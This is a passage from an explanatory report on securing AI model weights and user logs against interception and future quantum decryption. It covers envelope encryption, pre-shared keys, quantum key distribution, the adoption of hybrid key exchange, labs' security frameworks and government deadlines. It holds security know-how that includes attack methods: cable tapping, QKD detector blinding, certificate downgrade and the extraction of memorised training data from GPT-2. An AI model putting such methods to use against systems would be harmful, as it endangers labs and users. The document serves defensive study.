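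A second reply is that an engineer can learn methods from stolen weights by working out the model's architecture and studying how it represents information. But these insights also become outdated quickly. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, the methods of 2026 will need more than 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2035.

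The longest-lasting secrets in a model are the passages of training data it has memorised. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could be prompted to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from the web pages it was trained on. Someone with the weights can run such experiments without limits or supervision. If a lab trains a model on its users' conversations without removing the sensitive parts, fragments of those parts may end up in the weights. An attacker would recover much less this way than from the logs themselves, because models memorise mostly text that they have seen many times, but the weights would still have to stay secret for as long as the conversations.

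### How often weights cross a line that outsiders can record

No lab publishes figures on how often it transfers model weights between sites. During training at a single site, the weights and checkpoints can stay inside the building. The weights have to leave when the lab copies a finished model to the data centres that serve customers, and several labs also sell their models through cloud companies with sites around the world. A lab that sent a new version to 20 sites every month would make 240 transfers a year. An eavesdropper would need to record only one transfer completely, and could store all 240 for about $6,000 a year.

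Training across several sites creates far more traffic. A lab that follows the SL5 draft, by contrast, moves its weights on encrypted disks, so a cable tap cannot record them.

Most large companies connect their data centres by private fibre. This rules out an eavesdropper at an ordinary internet provider, but not one with access to the cable. According to files that The Washington Post published in October 2013, the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's outside the US. The companies had not encrypted all of that traffic because they regarded the links as internal. Google had already sped up its work on encrypting its links in June, after Snowden's first leaks. A lab has to assume that a capable state can record traffic on its private links too, so it needs the same key exchange there as on the public internet.

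User conversations are much easier to record. Each one crosses the customer's internet provider and often several other networks on its way to the lab. Many programs that use a model through its API also resend the whole conversation with every new message. If a user sends 20 messages, the program sends the first one 20 times, and an attacker who decrypts only the last connection can read everything up to that point.

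### Measures that shorten the exposure

A lab can't shorten the time a medical history must stay secret, but it can reduce how much of that history crosses a network. An app can remove names and account numbers on the user's device before it sends a question. The lab can also store the conversation on its server, so the app sends only the newest message instead of resending the earlier ones. This leaves more text in storage for an intruder to find. The better choice depends on whether the lab is more worried about eavesdroppers or intruders.

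Deleting logs protects against both intruders and future eavesdroppers. Once a log is deleted, it can't be copied to a backup site, a contractor's computer or the next training run, so it can't leak from those places and eavesdroppers can't record the transfers. Retention periods differ a lot. In August 2025, Anthropic extended the period from 30 days to five years for consumers who let the company train on their conversations. Over five years, a conversation may go through 60 times as many monthly backups as it would over 30 days.

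Labs don't always control how long they keep data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. Labs can avoid having to guard data or hand it over by not collecting it.

The lab can transfer weights less often, send them over private links, and carry the most sensitive ones on disks. Each step reduces the number of people who could record the traffic. These steps work best with a hybrid key exchange, which protects any traffic that someone still records.

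None of these measures affects traffic that an eavesdropper has already stored. A lab may be tempted to re-encrypt its files with new keys, as it would after an intrusion. But the eavesdropper has a separate copy, encrypted with the old session key:

eavesdropper's copy = AES(old session key, file)

lab's new copy = AES(new storage key, file)

An attacker who can break the recorded handshake can still recover the old session key, whatever the lab does to its own copy. Re-encryption protects only against someone who steals the stored file afterwards.

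## Sharing keys without public-key mathematics

A hybrid key exchange still depends on at least one mathematical problem remaining hard to solve. Two sites can avoid that dependence if someone carries a secret key from one site to the other, or if the sites establish a shared key by exchanging quantum states of light. Neither method helps much if another key in the same system is sent under breakable encryption, so a lab first has to know how its keys depend on one another.

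### How one key protects another

Operators of large storage systems commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and another encrypts that key:

1. The storage system generates a random 256-bit data key D and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A hardware security module encrypts D with a wrapping key W, which never leaves the module.
3. The storage system keeps AES(D, weights) next to AES(W, D) and erases D.
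4. A server that needs the model sends AES(W, D) to the module and asks for D. The module checks a policy, which might demand a listed machine, approved software and the consent of two people, and then releases D or refuses.

The lab can replace W by re-encrypting only the data keys. For a hundred models of 2.1 terabytes each, that means re-encrypting 3.2 kilobytes of keys instead of 210 terabytes of weights. The module also logs every request, but it can't detect an intruder who controls an approved server, because that server meets the policy.

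Thiergart and colleagues also specify that an accelerator receiving the weights must cut off the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting incoming data, and must encrypt everything again before restoring access.

### The public-key steps in the chain

The chain above uses only AES, so Shor's algorithm has nothing to attack. Public-key methods usually come in when a key has to move:

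| Step | Common method | What a CRQC could recover from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Importing a wrapping key into a cloud provider's module | The customer encrypts W with the module's RSA public key | W, and with it every data key that W protects |
| Sending a backup to another site | The lab encrypts D with the other site's RSA public key | Every data key sent to that site under the same RSA key |
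| Releasing D to attested hardware | The machine creates a key pair, and the module encrypts D with the public half | D |
| Sending D over the network | A TLS connection with X25519 | D, unless something else also encrypts it |

When a machine requests a key, it includes a fingerprint of its new public key in the attestation report that its processor signs. The signature shows that the public key belongs to the approved machine and not to someone intercepting the request. Even if nobody can forge the report today, an eavesdropper can record the encrypted data key and decrypt it later if RSA is broken. Replacing the RSA step with ML-KEM or a hybrid prevents this. The signing key in the chip is harder to replace, and MeriTalk reports that the NSA told operators on 2 December to plan for new hardware where necessary.

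Suppose a thief copies an encrypted backup together with its AES-256 data key, which the lab encrypted with RSA-2048. The thief cannot guess the data key, but a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) could recover it by factoring the RSA modulus, which Gidney estimates would take under a week. AES-256 therefore protects this backup no better than RSA-2048 does. If the lab used the same RSA key for a thousand backups, that one factorization would unlock all of them.

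### Pre-shared keys

Two modules that already share an AES key can use it to encrypt all the data keys they exchange later, but somebody has to deliver that first key. A lab can generate it as 256 random bits in one module, split it into two strings that each reveal nothing on their own, and send each string with a different courier. The receiving module combines the strings to recover the key.

The bits must be truly random. Fluhrer, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *RFC 8784*, warn against deriving the key from a password, because an attacker who impersonates the server can test likely passwords on an ordinary computer. Their specification adds a pre-shared key to IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two sites' gateways. The gateways agree on keys through a protocol called IKEv2:

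1. They run an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive several keys, including one called SK_d′.
2. One gateway sends the identifier of a pre-shared key, but not the key itself.
3. Both look up the pre-shared key, PPK, and compute

SK_d = PRF(PPK, SK_d′ ‖ 1)

The keys that encrypt the sites' traffic all derive from SK_d. Someone with a CRQC can calculate SK_d′ from a recording but still lacks the PPK needed to calculate SK_d, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the PPK.

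Administrators can easily get less protection than they expect. IKEv2's older pre-shared key proves identity but isn't used to derive the encryption keys, so it doesn't protect against later decryption. The new key is optional by default during an upgrade, so two gateways will connect without it if one of them isn't configured. A lab should make it mandatory once every gateway has its keys. This method also doesn't protect the first IKEv2 session, which the gateways use to negotiate. The IETF's *RFC 9867* describes an alternative that mixes the key in earlier and lets gateways adopt a new pre-shared key without starting over.

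TLS 1.3 has a place for a pre-shared key at the start of its key schedule. In an ordinary connection, zeros fill that place:

earlier secret = Extract(0, pre-shared key)

TLS hashes the result once more and combines it with the secrets from the key exchange to produce the handshake secret. In basic TLS 1.3, a pre-shared key replaces the server's certificate, though an extension from 2020 allows both. TLS also permits sessions that use a pre-shared key without a separate key exchange. A lab should avoid that mode for weights, because anyone who steals the key can read every recorded session that used it.

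#### What a stolen key exposes

If the gateways combine a pre-shared key with X25519, an attacker needs both the key and a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) to read recorded traffic. An attacker with both can read everything recorded on that link while the key was in use. If the gateways also use ML-KEM, the attacker has to break that too.

Changing the key regularly limits the damage if one is stolen, provided both sites erase each old key. Between deliveries, the sites can replace the key every night with a hash of itself. Because the hash is hard to reverse, a thief who takes today's key can't calculate yesterday's. The thief can still calculate later keys until the sites switch to a newly delivered one.

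#### Four data centres

A lab with n sites needs one key for each pair:

n(n − 1)/2 = 4 × 3/2 = 6

Four sites, A, B, C and D, have a link between every pair, which makes six links. Each site stores three keys, one for each of its links. On the first of each month, every gateway switches to the next key for each link and erases the old one after the last session has changed over. A key for the link between A and B might have the identifier "AB-2027-02". The six links use 72 keys a year, which take up 2,304 bytes at 32 bytes each. Two couriers who each visit all four sites every month make 96 visits a year.

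An intruder who copies the keys stored at A can use them against recordings of links AB, AC and AD, but not BC, BD or CD. If all sites shared one key, the same theft would affect all six links. Fluhrer and colleagues recommend against such group keys. The lab could deliver a year's keys at once to make fewer visits, but a thief at A would then get up to 36 keys instead of three.

Giving each pair of sites its own key is manageable for a few fixed sites, but the number of keys grows with the square of the number of sites. A hundred sites would need 4,950. Users need a key only with the lab, so a hundred million users would need a hundred million keys, and these would be hard to deliver securely. If the lab put each key in an app download, an eavesdropper could record the download, and a browser that has never contacted the lab has no key.

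Mobile networks do manage pre-shared keys on this scale, by giving every customer a SIM card with a key inside. The card maker has to send those keys to the operator, which gives attackers a chance to intercept them. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on files from Edward Snowden, that GCHQ and the NSA had intercepted SIM keys in bulk by breaking into the card maker Gemalto. The company agreed that an attack had probably taken place but denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys.

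### How quantum key distribution works

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses single photons (particles of light) instead of a courier to share keys. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first protocol, BB84, in 1984. It works because measuring a photon generally disturbs it.

A sender can encode a bit in a photon's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. In the "+" basis, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the "×" basis, the two diagonals mean 0 and 1. A receiver who measures in the sender's basis reads the right bit, but one who measures in the other basis gets 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original value.

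1. The sender picks a random bit and a random basis for each photon and sends it.
2. The receiver measures each photon in a basis of its own random choice.
3. Over an ordinary connection, the two announce their bases but not their bits. They keep the bits for which the bases match, about half of those received.
4. They reveal a random sample of the kept bits, count the disagreements and throw the sample away. If there are too many errors, they discard everything.
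5. They correct the remaining errors and hash the result into a shorter key, which removes whatever an eavesdropper may have learned.

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit sent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sender's basis | + | × | + | × | × | + | × | + |
| Receiver's basis | + | + | + | × | + | + | + | × |
| Bit read | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
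| Bit kept | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | – | – |

An eavesdropper can't copy a photon in an unknown state. Suppose they measure every photon and send on a replacement. They pick the wrong basis half the time, and the receiver then reads a wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the kept bits disagree:

½ × ½ = ¼

The chance that a sample of 50 bits shows no error is (¾)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million.

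Real fibres cause errors without any eavesdropper, so the two sides have to assume that an eavesdropper caused them all. For long keys and ideal equipment, an error rate e leaves this share of the kept bits as secret key:

1 − 2h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At 3% errors, 61% of the bits remain. At 11%, nothing does.

Most commercial systems use weak laser pulses, some of which contain two photons. An eavesdropper could keep one photon, wait for the two sides to announce the basis, and then measure it without causing an error. The sender therefore varies the brightness of the pulses at random, making some of them "decoys". The eavesdropper can't tell which pulses are decoys, so removing photons changes how many pulses of each brightness arrive.

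#### Proving who is at the other end

Like Diffie-Hellman, BB84 does not by itself stop an attacker who controls the line from running the protocol separately with each side. Neither side would see an unusual error rate. To prevent this, the two sides have to authenticate the messages in steps 3 to 5, either with a short key they already share or with digital signatures. If they start with a shared key, they can use QKD to continuously generate new ones.

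Using signatures reintroduces public-key mathematics, but they only need to be secure during the exchange. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026) point out in *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* that keys made before someone breaks the signatures stay secret.

The data itself is usually encrypted with AES, whose security depends on limits to an attacker's computing power. A lab could avoid that dependence with a one-time pad, which uses one key bit for each bit of data. At 7.4 kilobits of key per second, the average rate in a trial between two data centres, producing enough key for a 2.1 TB model would take 72 years. At 100 megabits per second, which researchers have exceeded over short distances, it would take about two days.

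### Distance and relays

Ordinary fibre absorbs about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so 1% of photons survive 100 km and 0.01% survive 200 km. Amplifiers can't help, because they would disturb the photons. Alotaibi and colleagues put the reach of a typical BB84 link at about 100 to 200 km. A different protocol, twin-field QKD, has reached 1,002 km in the laboratory.

Longer routes use trusted relays. If site A shares the key K₁ with a relay and site B shares K₂ with it, the relay sends K₁ ⊕ K₂ to B, which XORs it with K₂ to obtain K₁. An eavesdropper learns nothing from K₁ ⊕ K₂, but the relay knows both keys, so an intruder in any relay station can learn the keys that pass through it. China's fibre line from Beijing to Shanghai covers about 2,000 km with 32 relay stations. *Deployed trusted-node quantum key distribution over 300 km* (2026) describes a shorter route of the same kind.

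The two end sites can limit that risk by running ML-KEM directly with each other and combining the resulting secret with the QKD key. The relay then has only one of the two secrets.

### Field trials

The trial closest to an AI lab's needs linked two data centres over 46 km of installed fibre for 45 days. Alotaibi and colleagues report that the link produced an average of 7.4 kilobits of key per second, enough for about 29 new AES-256 keys each second. The gateways changed keys every two minutes, and 12 IPsec connections together carried 99.62 gigabits of data per second. A single connection reached 80 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer 2.1 TB in three and a half minutes. The team combined QKD with classical Diffie-Hellman and used no post-quantum scheme.

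Networks that combine quantum key distribution (QKD) with post-quantum cryptography often use the latter in a supporting role, such as authentication. In a 2021 trial in Jinan, China, 14 users on a city network authenticated their QKD exchanges with post-quantum signatures for 36 days. Without the signatures, they would have needed 91 pre-shared keys, one for each pair of users. *A Reconfigurable Multilayer Quantum Key Distribution Network over Existing Metropolitan Fibre* (2026) leaves post-quantum authentication to future work.

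Outdoor conditions can interrupt the supply of keys. *Secure Medical Data Transmission Using Quantum Key Distribution and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports more than 300,000 keys in ten days over a route of about 75 km. If each key had 256 bits, that is only about 89 bits per second. One link ran mostly through overhead cable, and its average error rate was too high to produce keys, so it worked only when the error rate fell below the limit.

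NEC and IBM Japan recently combined QKD with a post-quantum key exchange, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The two parties still identified themselves with ML-DSA-44 certificates, which rely on structured lattices. An attack on those lattices could therefore defeat the whole system's authentication if it were fast enough to use during a connection.

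Combining the keys also creates new ways to make mistakes. Each end normally uses an identifier to fetch the QKD key from a local server. Kathrin Hövelmanns and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can exploit protocols that don't authenticate this identifier along with the rest of the handshake. The servers also hold the keys in readable form, so Alotaibi and colleagues advise combining the QKD and ML-KEM secrets at the endpoint rather than on the server.

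### The agencies' reservations and the replies

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* advises against QKD for US national security systems unless the technology overcomes five limitations. The table lists them alongside replies that QKD supporters can make.

| The NSA's objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| QKD can't authenticate the sender | A short pre-shared key or a post-quantum signature can |
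| It needs special equipment that is hard to upgrade | A few important links may justify the equipment |
| Relays add cost and insider risk | An end-to-end ML-KEM exchange protects against a dishonest relay, and quantum repeaters may one day replace relays |
| Real devices fall short of the theory | Newer protocols remove some weaknesses, and post-quantum software has flaws too |
| An eavesdropper can stop the supply of keys | Anyone who can reach the cable can also cut it |

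European agencies are slightly more open to QKD. In their January 2024 *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, the French (ANSSI), German (BSI), Dutch (NLNCSA) and Swedish (Swedish Armed Forces) authorities see a practical use for QKD only in some niche cases. According to Alotaibi and colleagues, the paper accepts QKD in addition to post-quantum cryptography. Citing NCSC's *Quantum security technologies*, they also list Britain among the countries that don't recommend QKD as a replacement.

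Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf replied to the NSA in 2023 that some of its objections are unjustified and that technical progress should resolve the others. In *Applicability of QKD* (2023), Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues defend QKD, arguing that quantum communication offers provable security with no classical equivalent. They work for Terra Quantum, a company with an interest in QKD.

The reply on authentication is convincing, because a signature that only has to hold for a few seconds is much easier to trust than a key exchange that must hold for 30 years. The replies on relays and devices depend more on future progress. No commercial repeater can yet replace a chain of relays. The version of QKD that doesn't require users to trust their devices has worked only over a few metres in the laboratory. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues shone bright light into the detectors of two commercial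 QKD systems and controlled which bits the detectors registered, so an attacker could learn the key without causing the usual errors.

The proofs also allow a small chance of failure in every run, around 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ for commercial BB84 systems. Over a billion runs, these add up to a bound of 10% to 100% on the chance of at least one failure, which is too weak to guarantee much. Loïc Ferreira reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for a protocol that combines QKD with post-quantum cryptography. The bound is a worst case, not a predicted failure rate, but it weakens the claim that physics guarantees the security of every key.

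For the lab with four data centres, couriers provide the same independence from public-key mathematics as QKD. QKD can supply a fresh key every two minutes without anyone carrying it, so a thief who copies one key can read two minutes of traffic instead of a month's. But the lab has to equip up to six links and guard a relay wherever two sites are too far apart for a direct link. ANSSI's *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* accepts QKD as an extra layer on such point-to-point links, but warns that its cost shouldn't divert money from defending against current threats, which overwhelmingly don't exploit weaknesses in cryptography. The recorded thefts from AI companies didn't exploit such weaknesses either.

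## What networks, labs and governments have put in place

Up-to-date browsers already use hybrid key exchange with many websites. Outsiders can measure its use on the public internet, but it is much harder for them to check what AI labs do on their own networks. Most of the public information about that comes from the labs themselves.

### Hybrid key exchange on the web

In early December 2026, 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The table adds earlier figures from Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) and other reports based on the company's data. The last column covers Cloudflare customers' servers.

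| Date | Visitors' requests | All requests, including bots | Customers' servers that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 0.5% |
| Start of 2024 | Under 3% | – | – |
| Start of 2025 | – | – | Under 1% |
| July to September 2025 | – | 32% | – |
| End of 2025 | 52% | – | – |
| February 2026 | Over 60% | – | About 10% |
| July to September 2026 | – | 57% | 12.8% |
| Early December 2026 | 73% | – | 18% |

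Cloudflare has enabled the hybrid key exchange X25519MLKEM768 for every site it serves, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. The second column therefore mainly shows how many visitors have software that supports it, such as Chrome 131, Firefox 132 or later versions. The column counts requests, so people who browse more count for more, and it covers only Cloudflare's network.

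Automated programs lag behind browsers. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* gives the 57% for all traffic and says that bots made 35% of requests that quarter. If about 70% of people's requests used the hybrid at the time, only about a third of the bots' requests did:

(57.3 − 0.645 × 70) / 0.355 ≈ 34%

This estimate is rough, but it matters to AI labs because much of their business comes from customers' programs, which may run on old software for years.

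The last column covers the connection between Cloudflare and the customer's own server, known as the origin server. Cloudflare decrypts each visitor's request and, if it has no stored copy of the page, sends the request to the origin server over this second encrypted connection. An eavesdropper there may record the same conversation protected by X25519 alone, even if the visitor's browser used the hybrid.

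Support for the hybrid among origin servers grew at least tenfold between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Cloudflare attributes part of that growth to widely used encryption libraries, such as OpenSSL and the one in the Go programming language, whose new versions use the hybrid by default, so operators got it with a routine update.

The 18% figure gives a small, idle server the same weight as a busy one, so it doesn't measure what share of the traffic is safe. It also includes servers that support the hybrid but prefer X25519. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, gives a different measure from September. Cloudflare had tested the servers behind well over a million domains and chosen the best method for each domain, giving more weight to servers with more traffic. It chose the hybrid for about 33% of the domains, X25519 for 64% and another elliptic curve for the rest.

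### Delays and failed connections

In TLS 1.3, the side that opens a connection has to send its part of the key exchange before it knows what the other side supports. For years Cloudflare sent origin servers a 32-byte X25519 point and advertised support for a hybrid post-quantum key exchange without sending a key for it. A server that preferred the hybrid had to ask Cloudflare to start again, which added a round trip.

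Cloudflare did this because the hybrid's opening message doesn't fit into one network packet, and some old servers and firewalls can't handle a message split across two. When it sent the hybrid first in an earlier study, about 0.34% of the servers failed to complete the handshake.

Cloudflare now tests each origin server every day with one method at a time. If the hybrid works, Cloudflare first uses it for a small share of the traffic and reverts if the number of repeated handshakes rises. For the domains it has tested, the share of connections that needed a second attempt fell from about 52% to 3.7%, and the 90th-percentile connection time fell by more than 150 milliseconds.

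These savings come from guessing correctly and don't mean that the hybrid is faster than X25519. Google's Chrome team reported in 2024 that the longer opening message slowed the median desktop handshake by about 4%. Neither delay matters for a transfer of model weights that takes half an hour.

Compatibility is a bigger obstacle, at least for public-facing connections. Cloudflare lets customers require the hybrid key exchange on connections to their servers, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that all TLS 1.3 connections to a server will then fail if it doesn't support the hybrid. A lab can avoid this by upgrading its own servers before it changes the setting. Requiring the hybrid from users as well would turn many of them away, since 27% of browser connections to Cloudflare still don't use it.

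### Replacing the certificates

On most of these connections, the server still proves its identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Operators replaced the key exchange first because eavesdroppers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later.

Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for replacing both from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports that the US agencies' statement of 2 December also influenced the decision.

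Post-quantum signatures are so large that a connection with conventional certificates would have to exchange about 15 kilobytes, according to Tom's Hardware. Cloudflare and Google plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead, which let a browser check a short proof that a certificate is in a trusted register. Cloudflare intends to issue the first ones free of charge in early 2027, when Chrome is due to support them.

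From 15 March 2027, Chrome will also stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve. Moving to a somewhat larger curve would hardly slow down a quantum computer capable of breaking P-256, so Google may be guarding against another kind of attack.

For a while, many servers will have both old and post-quantum certificates so that old software can still connect. Ahmad and colleagues describe how an attacker with a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) could intercept the handshake, remove the offer of a post-quantum certificate and present a forged certificate of the old type. The only quick remedy is to stop accepting old certificates, which is impractical for the whole web but feasible for a lab that controls both ends of a link.

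### Clouds and the labs' own connections

Google has the longest public record of using post-quantum encryption among the large cloud companies. In 2022 it announced that it had added a hybrid of X25519 and a post-quantum method to the protocol that protects traffic between its own services. In 2025 Amazon Web Services added hybrids with ML-KEM to its key management service and to the services that store passwords and certificates. Microsoft has added ML-KEM to the cryptographic library that Windows and its Azure cloud use.

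If a lab uses an old program to fetch the data key for its weights, the connection will still fall back to X25519, whatever other key exchange methods the cloud company supports.

A failure at Cloudflare interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025, which shows that both relied on the company at the time. A user with a recent browser would therefore have had hybrid key exchange on the connection to Cloudflare. Anyone can check this connection with a free tool on Cloudflare Radar, which connects to a website and shows the key exchange method the two sides agree on. The tool can't test the connection from Cloudflare to the site's own servers, because for a site behind Cloudflare it reaches only Cloudflare's servers.

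Outsiders also can't measure how a lab protects the weights it sends between data centres, or the conversations it sends to a backup site, unless the lab publishes those figures or lets an auditor examine its links. The web statistics are a poor substitute, because a lab with a modern public website may still run old encryption equipment between its sites, or the reverse.

### What labs report about protecting their weights

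Anthropic has given one of the more detailed accounts of how a lab protects its model weights. It put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software.

Anthropic had also introduced egress limits, which it called preliminary. Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had taken over much of the network could hardly get the weights out before someone noticed. Its announcement gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

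Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The policy also excludes state-sponsored groups that target the company specifically. ASL-3 is therefore mainly a defence against criminals and other outsiders.

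The other large American labs published less detail in 2025:

| Lab | Document | What it says about weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Models with "High" capabilities need layered defences, restricted access and regular checks by outside auditors |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Recommends RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it |
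| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Restricts access to high-risk models to a small group and adds protection against hacking |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Aims to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state |

These documents mix plans with existing measures. Google DeepMind sets its targets on RAND's scale, so they are easy to compare with the experts' lists, but they don't show what the company has already built. Meta published its framework while it was still publicly releasing the weights of its main models, so theft of those weights was not a concern.

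The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competing model. It said OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers without a network connection, blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them, and checked fingerprints at the doors of some rooms. OpenAI also limited which employees could discuss a new model, according to the report. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 and SL4, but adopting a few of a level's measures is not enough to reach it.

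All of this comes from the companies themselves or from journalists relying on people close to them. Outside auditors have examined Anthropic and OpenAI under general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These auditors check whether a company follows the controls it has chosen, which is useful evidence about routine matters such as removing former employees' access. They don't test whether an attacker with a state's budget could steal the weights.

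Labs revise these policies often, so the table shows their position in 2025 and some commitments may since have changed.

### An outside estimate of the labs' level

Thiergart (2025) gave a rare overall estimate of frontier labs' security in *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025. She thought most labs were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun some SL4 measures, she thought, and others were at a much lower level. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no lab had stated its level publicly.

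Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. RAND rules out the practice at SL2, so a lab where it happened had not fully met even that level.

Her evidence is hard to weigh. She and Phil Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 members from across the industry, so she had better access to the labs' security teams than almost any other outsider. But she also campaigns for more spending on security, which gives her a reason to notice shortcomings. Most importantly, the estimate is 18 months old. A lab could have moved up a level since then, and attackers have improved.

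The estimate is consistent with the labs' documents. Neither Anthropic's ASL-3 nor xAI's target includes protection against the leading state groups that SL4 is meant to counter, and Google DeepMind recommended SL4 only for models that can automate AI research.

Thiergart explained that labs can't simply copy the government's methods because security clearances take too long, many essential engineers are not US citizens, and strictly compartmentalizing information would slow research too much. She suggested that the government reward labs for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

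### Deadlines for government systems

Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption, but mostly for their own systems. President Trump's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) requires federal agencies to adopt post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. These deadlines apply to "high value assets" and systems whose failure would have a severe effect. The order excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules.

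Two days later Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, set out how agencies should do this. He heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies' spending. His memo divides the work into five phases:

| Phase | Dates | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | List the encryption in use and make a plan |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Run trials and move some priority systems |
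| 3 | 2028–2030 | Replace key exchange in all priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | Replace signatures in those systems |
| 5 | By 2035 | Move the remaining systems |

Vought adds other highly sensitive systems to the priority group and suggests including those whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. Agencies had until 22 October to submit their plans. They must also make all their systems crypto-agile, so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system. Vought wants programs to read the choice of algorithm from a settings file, which an administrator can change without waiting for new software.

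He allows hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and says agencies should examine their drawbacks first. CIRG is more favourable and encourages hybrids. Under the memo's technical appendix, agencies should also avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. This seems to rule out pre-shared keys, which could work for a lab with four data centres but would be far harder to distribute across the whole federal government.

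In October, NIST published the final version of its timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable encryption. It will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). Data owners may keep using a deprecated method after assessing the risk.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations finish planning their migration to post-quantum cryptography by 2028, migrate their most important systems by 2031 and complete the migration by 2035. Biometric Update reports that the centre kept those dates after Anthropic published its lattice papers.

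If a CRQC appeared in 2030, all these dates would be too late for some data. An agency that met the first US deadline on its last day could have sent recordable traffic under X25519 for four more years, and less important systems could continue until 2035. Cloudflare, a large network company, thinks it can move much faster and has set a date of 2027. The government may find it harder to buy what it needs. In November its main purchasing agency was still asking companies which post-quantum products they had, with answers due on 7 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues RFI on Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness*.

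#### How the deadlines could reach a lab

None of these documents directly requires an AI lab to change the encryption on its own network, but a lab that sells to the US government may have to do so under its contracts. Trump's order gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The National Law Review describes this as the start of a common regime for federal contractors.

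How much this protects will depend on which systems it covers. A rule limited to systems that handle government data would cover an agency's conversations with a chatbot but might leave out the links the lab uses to move its weights. Suppliers to national security systems face an earlier date, since the NSA wants new equipment for those systems to meet its CNSA 2.0 rules from January 2027.

### Laws on the security of weights

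Laws on AI safety do apply to labs directly, but they set few technical requirements:

| Rule | Duty concerning weights | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | A list of specific protections | Companies that signed it |
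| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Large frontier developers, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar published plan | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 |

The EU's duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The Act doesn't define "adequate", and following the code is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirement but can show compliance another way.

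The code is the most specific of these texts. Companies have to plan for attacks by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a state. They should keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. The code also covers confidential computing, limits on output from the model's interfaces, background checks and tests by outside experts. An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version names no level.

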